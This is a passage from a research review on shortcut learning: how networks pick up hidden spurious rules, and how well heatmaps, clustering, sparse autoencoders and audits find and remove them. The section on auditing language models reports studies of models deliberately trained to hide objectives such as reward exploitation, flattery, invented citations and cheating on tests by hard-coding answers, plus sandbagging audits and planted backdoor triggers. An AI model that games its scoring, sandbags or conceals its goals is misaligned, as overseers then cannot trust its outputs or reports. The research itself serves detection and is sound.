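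To test whether models use these links, the researchers gave a language model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. They compared the 50 words most strongly linked to each label with the 50 least linked. The model gave the label a higher probability when shown the most strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. This fits the argument that larger datasets make slight biases easier to learn, but the RTE model was also of a different type. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently inside a real sentence.

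By this argument, nearly every word that writers use out of habit will become informative in a large enough dataset. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that words will almost always be informative but denies that this makes them all spurious. He imagines restaurant reviews in which people tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. If α is the strength of this tendency, (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive, or 60% when α is 0.2. The word "delicious" is also linked to positive reviews, but because it expresses the reviewer's opinion. Replacing it with "greasy" reverses that opinion, whereas replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail in a town that prefers sushi, while one that relies on "delicious" will fail only if the word changes its meaning or the writer negates it.

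Individual words would reveal nothing about whether a review is positive only if reviewers negated their adjectives exactly half the time, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". Eisenstein concludes that such data will be extremely rare, and that finding the harmful links takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics. Eisenstein's account of which rules are dangerous seems better than that of Gardner and colleagues, but they are right that a sensible cue can mislead a model. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the same point about "amazing", which signals praise except when it is used sarcastically.

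### Why networks prefer easy cues

The data do not fully determine which rule a model learns. Both horse-recognition programs were trained on pictures with the copyright tag, but only one relied on it. One influence besides the data is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn easy cues.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that could be classified by either an easy cue or a hard one. Each image in one class joined a picture of a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a truck. Four networks of different designs learned to classify the images perfectly, and all of them used only the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles didn't change their answers, but randomly swapping the digits reduced them to guessing. One of these designs got 95.4% right when it had only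 the vehicles, so the harder cue could also be learned.

In that experiment, the digit was at least as reliable as the vehicle, so relying on it didn't lower accuracy on the test set. The researchers then built artificial data in which the easy cue was less reliable. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was usually above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, but in 10% of examples it was too close to zero to be informative. A model that used only this number would get half of those right by chance and score 95%. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between positive and negative examples, so separating them took six cut-offs instead of one.

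Networks that trained without the first number learned the bands and scored 100%. With that number included, six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled it. They scored at least 98% on their training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the unclear ones instead of learning the bands. This goes further than the earlier argument that shortcuts survive because they raise the test score, since these networks learned a shortcut that lowered it.

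Shah and colleagues only conjecture that simplicity bias is as strong in ordinary data, where one cue is rarely so much easier to learn than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that demonstrations of the bias used partly artificial data because features had no general definition. They define features rigorously and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

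Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of a shortcut that carries information, so they measured only the excess:

shortcut bias = (network's reliance on the shortcut) − (ideal classifier's reliance)

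One of the networks had a bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the artificial data, the main cue was right 90% of the time, but amplifying a less reliable cue enough made networks prefer it. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and networks without nonlinear units had little bias.

They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network relies more on cue 1 than on cue 2 when

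a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is the strength of the cue in the input and μ increases with its reliability. For a cue that is right 90% of the time, μ is 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time it is 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The formula rests on several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, which could be very slight.

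In pictures, a cue can be more available because it is bigger. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, where they set the bird to match the label 99% of the time, the network used the background more than an ideal classifier would. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings. This may help explain why so many of the cues in ImageNet are backgrounds.

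How easily a network learns a shortcut is hard to separate in practice from how reliably that shortcut predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of availability was higher when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the true label. The measure also cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple patterns can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's, and cleaning the data would not solve that problem.

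### What the learning method amplifies

For models that learn without labels, Kauffmann and colleagues attribute Clever Hans effects less to the data than to learning methods that amplify some features and suppress others.

Their best evidence comes from the factory defect detector, because they could change the method and keep the pictures. The original detector squared the difference between a new picture x and a stored picture u at each pixel, but the researchers also tried other powers p:

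distance = Σ |xᵢ − uᵢ|ᵖ

Suppose a scratch changes 10 pixels by 1 each, while grain in the photograph changes 1,000 background pixels by 0.1 each. The table shows how much the scratch and the grain would each add to the distance, next to the F1 scores the researchers measured before and after switching to smoother resizing.

| Power p | Added by scratch | Added by grain | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing |
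|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

On the original pictures, the three versions performed almost equally well, and the most fragile one scored highest. A higher power makes small differences count for less, so the detector depends less on grain. The data matter as well as the method, because the detectors could not have used the grain if the original resizing had removed it.

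The evidence about CLIP is less direct. Its caption-matching task may explain its sensitivity to text and faces, but the networks that Kauffmann and colleagues compared it with were trained on different pictures as well as a different task. In the X-ray experiment, the two causes probably combined. PubMedCLIP's training made it sensitive to printed text, and merging the hospital sources made that text predict the diagnosis.

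### Same score, different rules

Which rule a model learns can also depend partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data held back from training. These models may behave very differently in other settings.

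They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, the rate is 0.3. If β is 0.8 and D is 2, the rate is also 0.3. The two versions fit the early case counts equally well, but in the first about 40% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 8%. More precise early counts would not help anyone choose between them.

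The researchers trained 50 copies of the neural network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

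A second experiment tested how much language models rely on gender stereotypes. The team trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then trained each one further, 20 separate times, to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated a sentence about, say, a nurse to the same sentence about a woman than to the same sentence about a man. They compared these gaps with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with similar scores.

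The differences between these identically trained copies point to underspecification, meaning that the data alone don't determine which rule a model learns. They also suggest that a team that knew what to test for could sometimes choose a copy that avoids the shortcut and is just as accurate.

The problem also occurs in linear models. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 of these to predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection of variants from groups of closely related ones. The models did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on non-British patients (the rank correlation was 0.135).

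Recent medical studies treat underspecification as a practical problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence researchers need before claiming that one imaging model beats another, because changing only the random seed can produce significant differences. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer model for curves that move in the wrong direction, such as risk falling where doctors expect it to rise.

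Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the easiest cue, is probably compatible with underspecification, where networks differ from seed to seed, because the effect of each depends on the cues. In Shah's experiment, a digit was so much easier to learn than a vehicle that every network relied on the digit. When two cues are about equally easy and agree on nearly every training example, small random differences can decide which one a network uses.

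Researchers can roughly tell these explanations apart by what makes a rule disappear. The table shows what to expect if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Retrain with a new seed | Use another learning method | Add data from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions or collection | rule stays | rule usually stays | rule stays |
| Chance link | rule usually stays | rule may stay | rule weakens |
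| Learning method | rule stays | rule changes | rule usually stays |
| Underspecification | rule may change | rule may change | rule may change |

The asthma rule fits the first row, since several methods learned it. Mu and Andreas's igloo rule, which appeared in one scene-recognition network but not across the others, looks more like the last row. Most real cases are mixtures, because the data determine which cues are available, while the learning method and the seed influence which of them a model uses.

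### Does every dataset contain such rules?

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every medical model has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong", but he cited no study or count. His 2022 slides say that such problems appear every time his group applies a glass-box model to a new dataset. The slides don't list all the datasets or define what counts as a problem, so nobody else can check the claim.

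The claim is most convincing for records of treated patients, where treatment effects are hard to avoid, and weaker for other medical data. In the professionally curated COVID-19 scans and the Parkinson's recordings, for example, researchers found little sign of the shortcuts they looked for.

Some of the six wrong rules may also be due to chance. The pneumonia model has 46 single curves. If each had a 5% chance of showing a strange bump by accident, about two would show one. Caruana's team acknowledged that the jump in risk at age 86 may be one of these.

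The claim that every dataset has flaws is also much weaker for a large dataset than for a small one. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had only a 1% chance of containing a harmful cue, independently of the others, the whole collection would almost certainly contain at least one. The surveys flagged a cue in 23% to 40% of the classes they covered, so they found nothing in most classes. A flaw in the data, such as the horse tag, does not necessarily become a rule in every model trained on that data.

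Published cases are a poor guide to how common these rules are, because a striking failure makes a better paper than an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose 100 teams each inspect a model and 30 find a harmful rule. If 24 of those 30 publish and 7 of the other 70 do, 77% of the published studies will report a harmful rule, although only 30% of the teams found one. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because searches that find nothing often leave no public record. Researchers also tend to inspect data they already distrust, such as X-rays merged from two hospitals.

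It is unclear what a dataset without hidden rules would look like. By Gardner's standard, it would have no single word or other simple feature that predicts the label. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset for testing how language models reason about time, comes close. Its builders generated the sentences from templates, ran Gardner's test as they went, and changed words and templates that predicted the label. Most words in the finished dataset have no detectable link to a label, and the main exception, "Vita", has only a weak one. But few datasets allow this much control. A small dataset can also pass because the test cannot detect slight biases in it, and combinations of words might still predict the label when no single word does.

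Eisenstein's standard is more useful for judging harm because it allows informative cues as long as changing them would change the correct label. A hospital could not meet it with statistics alone, since someone would have to know which correlations come from the disease and which from its treatment. A randomised trial would show this only for the treatment it randomised.

Researchers could test Caruana's claim more fairly by drawing medical datasets at random, instead of starting with suspicious ones, and deciding in advance what counts as a harmful rule for a particular use. Doctors would then judge the curves without knowing that some came from models trained on shuffled labels. If they found half a dozen faults in those curves too, the count would depend more on how doctors read curves than on the data.

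## How reliably does inspection find rules nobody suspected?

The horse tag and the aeroplane padding show that inspection can expose a rule nobody suspected, but not how many other rules the same researchers missed in the same networks. Nobody can count those misses in an ordinary network, because nobody has a complete list of the rules it learned.

Researchers test how reliably inspection finds hidden rules by planting one. They add a cue to the training data, such as a tag on every picture of one class, train a network on the result and confirm that it uses the cue. Then they try an inspection method on the network, or show its explanations to people who don't know about the cue. If they also include networks trained without the cue, they can measure how often inspection finds the planted rule and how often it reports a rule that isn't there.

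### Heatmaps when the cue is unknown

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who receives a finished network without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to detect arthritis in X-rays of knees and to recognise dog breeds. They linked one class to a cue, which was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes and calculated

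score = (pictures that move to the linked class) / (all pictures tested)

A network counted as having the planted rule if it had a score above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The team compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An ideal heatmap for a network with the tag rule would mark only the tag. The table gives the range across four heatmap methods.

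| Heatmaps compared | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with tag rule, tagged pictures, against the ideal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network, tagged pictures, against the same ideal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| One network against the other, pictures without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

Heatmaps worked fairly well when someone knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it. But they also partly highlighted the tag for normal networks, even though those networks ignored it. On dog breeds, the simplest method matched the ideal better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network with the rule (0.71). No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

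The last row is closest to the engineer's situation, because she has no reason to pick out tagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not have alerted her. A low similarity shows that the two networks' heatmaps differ, but not that either looks wrong, so the numbers alone are hard to interpret. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise these measures for the same reason in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.97 on the measure in the first row, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.

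Adebayo and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by asking 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible irrelevant cues and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal, no warning | Planted rule, no warning | Normal, warning | Planted rule, warning |
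|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed network. When people had no warning, heatmaps and concept scores made them less enthusiastic about it, but they still rated it 3, the middle of the scale. That one-point drop may be partly noise, because people who had a warning but no explanations rated the flawed network a point higher than the normal one.

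Cardozo and colleagues replied that the explanations do contain useful evidence. They trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. Using heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on pictures that lacked the cue. They conclude that much of this evidence is invisible to people. But their classifier learned from 70 networks with the same cue, so building it required knowing the cue.

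### Abnormal networks and planted triggers

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether visualisations reveal that a network is abnormal at all. They compared 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seed. For each method they calculated

anomaly score = (average distance from the normal networks' images) / (average distance between the normal networks' images)

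where the images are the heatmaps or other visualisations for the same 50 photographs. A method detected an abnormal network if its average score was higher than that of every normal one.

Ten of the abnormal networks were trained in unusual ways that mostly lowered their ordinary test accuracy. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had backdoors, four were trained on pictures with the class number printed in the corner, three were trained without any pictures from one of the classes, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

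| Method | Unusual training (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed number (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

(The first four methods produce heatmaps. A caricature is an artificial picture that shows what a layer responds to in a photograph.)

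The methods did best where an ordinary test would already have raised concern. However, none detected the networks with a missing class, even though these misclassified every picture of that class. Integrated gradients and caricatures together would have caught 20 of the 24, so combining methods helps, but each added method also increases the chance of a false alarm. The 20 of 24 figure is optimistic for practical use because an inspector rarely has a dozen normal copies for comparison.

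Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked whether people could identify the cue itself. They trained a ResNet-50 to give wrong answers in response to 12 triggers. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". The network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

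The patches and styles do not appear in ordinary test pictures, so a heatmap of one cannot show them. Casper and colleagues therefore tested 16 heatmap tools on pictures that contained a trigger patch. Most tools struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and uses no information about the network.

The team then tried nine tools that need no pictures of the trigger, because they search for images that produce a chosen answer. They asked 1,000 people to use the results to pick the real trigger from eight options, a list that a real inspector would not have. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. People had little success with the styles. Showing the output of all nine tools together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

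### Clustering when the groups are very small

Lapuschkin's team used SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to find the aeroplane padding they had missed when checking by hand, but one find is not enough to estimate a success rate.

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using small datasets in which a planted cue matched the label almost perfectly, as might happen in a hospital with few patients. They used SpRAy to sort the pictures into groups for repair methods that need group labels, and ran those methods once with the true group labels and once with SpRAy's. SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or one group was very small.

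This may be because the cue is so common. If a class has 500 pictures and 98% of them contain the cue, only ten lack it, and their heatmaps could easily end up in a larger cluster or look like scattered exceptions. The heatmaps with the cue would form the main cluster, which an inspector looking for oddities might take for normal. Delzer and Bender also knew which cue they had planted, so finding one nobody had thought of would probably be harder. Even so, they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling pictures by hand.

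### How far to trust sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding unsuspected rules, because they list a network's features without anyone having to name them first. But an inspector who reads the list relies on it being reasonably complete and on the network using the features in it.

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how it was trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from the same language models. In one comparison, only 2% of the features closely matched those of a reference autoencoder when training used a hundredth of the reference's data, and 29% did when it used a tenth. The autoencoders trained on less data still reconstructed the activity almost as well. A hidden rule could therefore have its own clear feature in one autoencoder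 but be spread over several features in another. This mismatch may matter less than it appears to, because earlier research cited in the paper found that features that change between training runs carry little predictive information.

A feature can also have a sensible meaning and no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a very small network whose true features were known. An autoencoder counted as "recovering" a feature if one of its units had nearly the same direction as the feature (cosine similarity of at least 0.90). Switching off the matched unit changed nothing for 17 of 22 recovered features in a poorly trained autoencoder, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one.

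Inspection can miss a feature partly because a crowded network can store two features in opposite directions. The usual method of matching autoencoder units to features ignores the sign, so it matches the same unit to both. But the autoencoder turns negative values into zero, so the unit can only be active for one of them. An inspector who watched that unit for the other feature would wrongly conclude that the network never used that feature.

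Bal then looked for 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an old language model. Seven had a close match, and one of the seven had no effect. The 76 without a close match may be the larger concern for someone searching for hidden rules, although the layer Bal examined may not represent some of them.

One of the standard benchmarks researchers use to choose between autoencoders concerns spurious correlations. It is based on the experiment by Marks and colleagues in which switching off gender features improved a classifier of professions, and it measures how much of a planted bias disappears when software switches off the features most closely linked to it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this score sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, which would imply that training made it worse. When the software switched off many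 features at once on artificial data with known features, the score fell as the autoencoder's quality rose.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this benchmark and a related one to evaluate autoencoders. His result means that a high benchmark score is poor evidence that an autoencoder will help someone find a shortcut. It does not undermine the original experiment, because Marks and colleagues measured the repaired classifier's accuracy directly.

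### Audits of language models

In a 2025 exercise, four teams examined a language model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit its scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams identified the hidden objective. That figure alone does not show how much looking inside the model helped them. In a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the team had some internal access but judged only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

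Exercises with people are too slow to compare many tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

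The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internal activity. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

Internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, helped with only some of the models. They worked best on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess it. On those models, the average success rate was 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with conversation alone. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

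One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An investigating agent that could only talk to the model discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed active features for regulation, asked the model about it, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Two tools that gave no access to the model's internals led to success in 15 of 16.

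In another case, the agent did not follow a useful lead from the autoencoder. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Features for the format of programming contests were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is weak by late 2026 standards, which could partly explain the low scores for internal tools.

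The value of inspection also depends on whether the model can describe its own rule. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark with planted rules, tests this. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it questions worked at least as well as any internal method. When its explanation was missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution added useful information, but most other internal methods still failed. Models may often leave out or misdescribe rules learned from ordinary data too. For example, the hiring models that Karvonen and Marks studied never mentioned race or gender in their explanations.

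*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives the clearest case for internal access. The researchers changed a concept inside the model instead of in the prompt, and often found substantial bias where a standard test of inputs and outputs showed little. Altering the inputs in a different way then confirmed that the bias was real, so a different behavioural test could have found it without internal access.

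### Are planted rules like natural ones?

Results with planted rules are useful only if natural rules are about as hard to find. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so real faults may be much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues are similarly concerned because brief training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a language model.

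Other differences make planted rules harder to find. The models in *AuditBench* had learned to conceal their behaviour, whereas ordinary training does not teach an image network to hide a shortcut. Heatmaps of ordinary test pictures are also more likely to show a landmine's cue than to show most backdoor triggers.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a habit affects inspection. They taught small language models three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An inspection method that worked on one version could still do much worse on another.

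The most realistic version mixed the habit into the data that had originally shaped the model's answers, instead of adding it in a separate round of training. The habit was often harder to identify by inspection in this version than in the others, and it was usually harder still in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Natural shortcuts also come from the main training data, so tests that add a rule in a separate round, as is usual, probably overstate how well inspection works.

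Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that the training method affects what researchers conclude about inspection. They planted demographic biases in models' clinical reasoning, and they recommend checking that a model with a planted bias keeps its general abilities and still writes naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is still unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps equally with natural ones. A success rate such as 58% therefore applies to one set of planted models and is not the chance of finding a hidden harmful rule in a hospital's neural network.

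### False alarms

Some inspection tools create false leads. In *AuditBench*, one tool shifted a model's internal activity towards honesty before the model answered. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A heatmap can make a bad rule look sensible or a good one look odd. If it is centred on the lungs, for example, the network may still be responding to a chest drain. In Breakout, the relevance in the corners of the screen looked odd but reflected good play. People tend to judge a heatmap by whether it marks the right object, so they are likely to miss a rule that uses the right region for the wrong reason.

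A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, because a false lead can be checked, while nothing prompts anyone to check a rule the inspector missed. Suppose an inspector reviews 50 features, one of which reflects a harmful rule, and wrongly suspects 10% of the harmless ones. The inspector then has about five false leads and at most one real one. If an edited picture can settle each case, the false leads add little work.

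### Inspection and its rivals

Testing a model on data from another source can reveal that it relies on a shortcut before anyone knows what the shortcut is, as the Indiana X-rays did for Zech's pneumonia detector. But choosing that source requires some idea of what should differ from the original data, and if performance falls, researchers can't tell why from the score alone.

Another option is to search the existing test data for groups on which the model does badly. Testing many groups produces false alarms, though a stricter threshold would remove most of them. More fundamentally, this search compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it would miss the asthma rule, which fits the records.

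Counterfactual inputs avoid this problem because they don't use recorded outcomes. The tester changes one part of the input and sees how the prediction changes. A program could change each of the 46 facts in turn for all 14,199 pneumonia patients. That would take about 650,000 predictions, which a network with 600 weights could make in seconds. Nobody would have to suspect a particular fact first, though a doctor would still have to judge which changes in the predictions made no medical sense. Photographs are much harder to test this way because they have no list of facts to change one by one, but inspection can suggest what to edit.

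Few studies compare these approaches on the same models. The closest is a November 2026 experiment that Liu and Yang report in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted fault: predicted risk that was too low for one subgroup, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in predicted risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the models by choosing inputs and reading the predictions.

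GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 faults, but they knew which kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of fault, so the experiment does not show how well it would find a kind nobody had anticipated.

The audits produced many false or trivial reports. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted fault. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, while 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing the program could find. The planted fault was easy to pick out in the successful audits, because it came first on the list in 68 of 69.

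Access to the weights made little difference. For the two neural networks without planted faults, GPT-6 Astra's description explained 95.1% of the variation in predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), reached a similar conclusion for simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights. When a model has a few dozen named inputs, systematically testing those inputs seems to work as well as inspecting the weights. Neither study tested photographs or free text, where nobody can try every relevant change.

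GPT-6 Astra missed only one fault in that model, and missed it in all three audits. The fault was a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction, like asthma in the pneumonia records. In the original stroke model, this factor changed the log odds of death by an average of 0.29, the smallest effect that Liu and Yang reversed. Asthma had an even smaller effect in the pneumonia records, lowering the odds of death by 20%, or 0.22 in log odds. A similar audit might therefore have missed the asthma rule too, even with instructions to look for effects that contradict medical knowledge.

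## Can a hidden rule be removed once it is found?

After finding a hidden rule in an additive model, Caruana can redraw the asthma curve. A deep network has no separate curve for each cue, so its builders have to retrain it under different conditions or alter its internal activity. Most methods for doing so need labels showing which examples contain the cue, and these labels are often harder to get than the software.

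### Six kinds of repair

A developer can try to remove a hidden rule by changing the training data while keeping the network's design and training procedure the same. Pomerleau did this when he added patches to ALVINN's road images, and a developer could crop the copyright tag out of the horse pictures. Some cues can't be cropped out, such as the effects of treatment in hospital records. The change also has to affect the cue. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary the training pictures without targeting the cue, and accuracy stayed the same on three of their five datasets. Developers who have labels for the cue can instead discard examples until the cue no longer predicts the answer, but this can mean discarding most of the data. If the cue matches the label in 98%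 of 1,000 images, split evenly between two classes, only 40 images remain.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that the earlier layers detect both the cue and the real evidence but the last layer gives the cue too much weight. The retraining sample contains equal numbers of examples from the four combinations of label and cue, so the smallest group limits its size. Builders need cue labels for these images, which should preferably be ones the network has not seen before.

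Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) can change every layer. It replaces the average loss over all examples with

the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss in group g)

so success on a common group can no longer make up for errors on a rare one. In practice, the software trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with a high loss. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant. With groups of 392 and 8 images, this addition is seven times as large for the smaller group. Every training and validation example needs a cue label. A large network can also memorise eight images, which brings their loss close to zero but does not help with new ones, so builders have to limit training, for example with strong weight decay.

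Projection removes the cue from the network's internal activity. Builders use labelled examples to find the direction that represents the cue in one layer. They then set every example's value in that direction to the average for examples without the cue, so later layers cannot use it to tell the classes apart. Karvonen and Marks made a similar edit to remove race and gender from hiring decisions, and Marks's earlier team switched off gender features in a text classifier. Projection does damage if the direction also carries real evidence. It also affects every class, so an edit that stops a network from using water to recognise ducks could make it worse at recognising lakeshores.

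A reliance penalty allows the network to represent the cue but discourages it from using it:

total loss = task loss + λ × measured reliance

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding the cue and less on the task. One measure of reliance on the cue is (∇s(z) · v)², the square of how quickly the output s changes as the activity z moves in the cue's direction v. Squaring makes increases and decreases both count. To find v, builders need some examples with the cue and some without it.

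Suppose a network computes its score for "water bird" as w₁ × bird + w₂ × background, where each input is 1 for water and −1 for land. If the background always matches the bird in training, the score equals (w₁ + w₂) × bird. The weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) therefore have the same task loss, but the first pair misclassifies any water bird on land. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the loss for the first pair and nothing for the second.

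Counterfactual distillation corrects the training data without cue labels. An image generator changes a training picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, either a person who knows the subject or a second model trained on unbiased data, then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose a network relies on a watermark to recognise smiles. The generator makes the watermark bolder on a picture of a serious face, which changes the network's answer to "smiling". The teacher labels the face "not smiling", and the builders add the edited picture to the training data with that label. After enough of these corrections, the watermark no longer predicts the label, and the builders retrain the network.

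Bender and colleagues found that this works even when the original data contain no counterexamples, whereas DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group. But it needs a lot of computing power and a good image generator. On tissue images from two hospitals, their preferred generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

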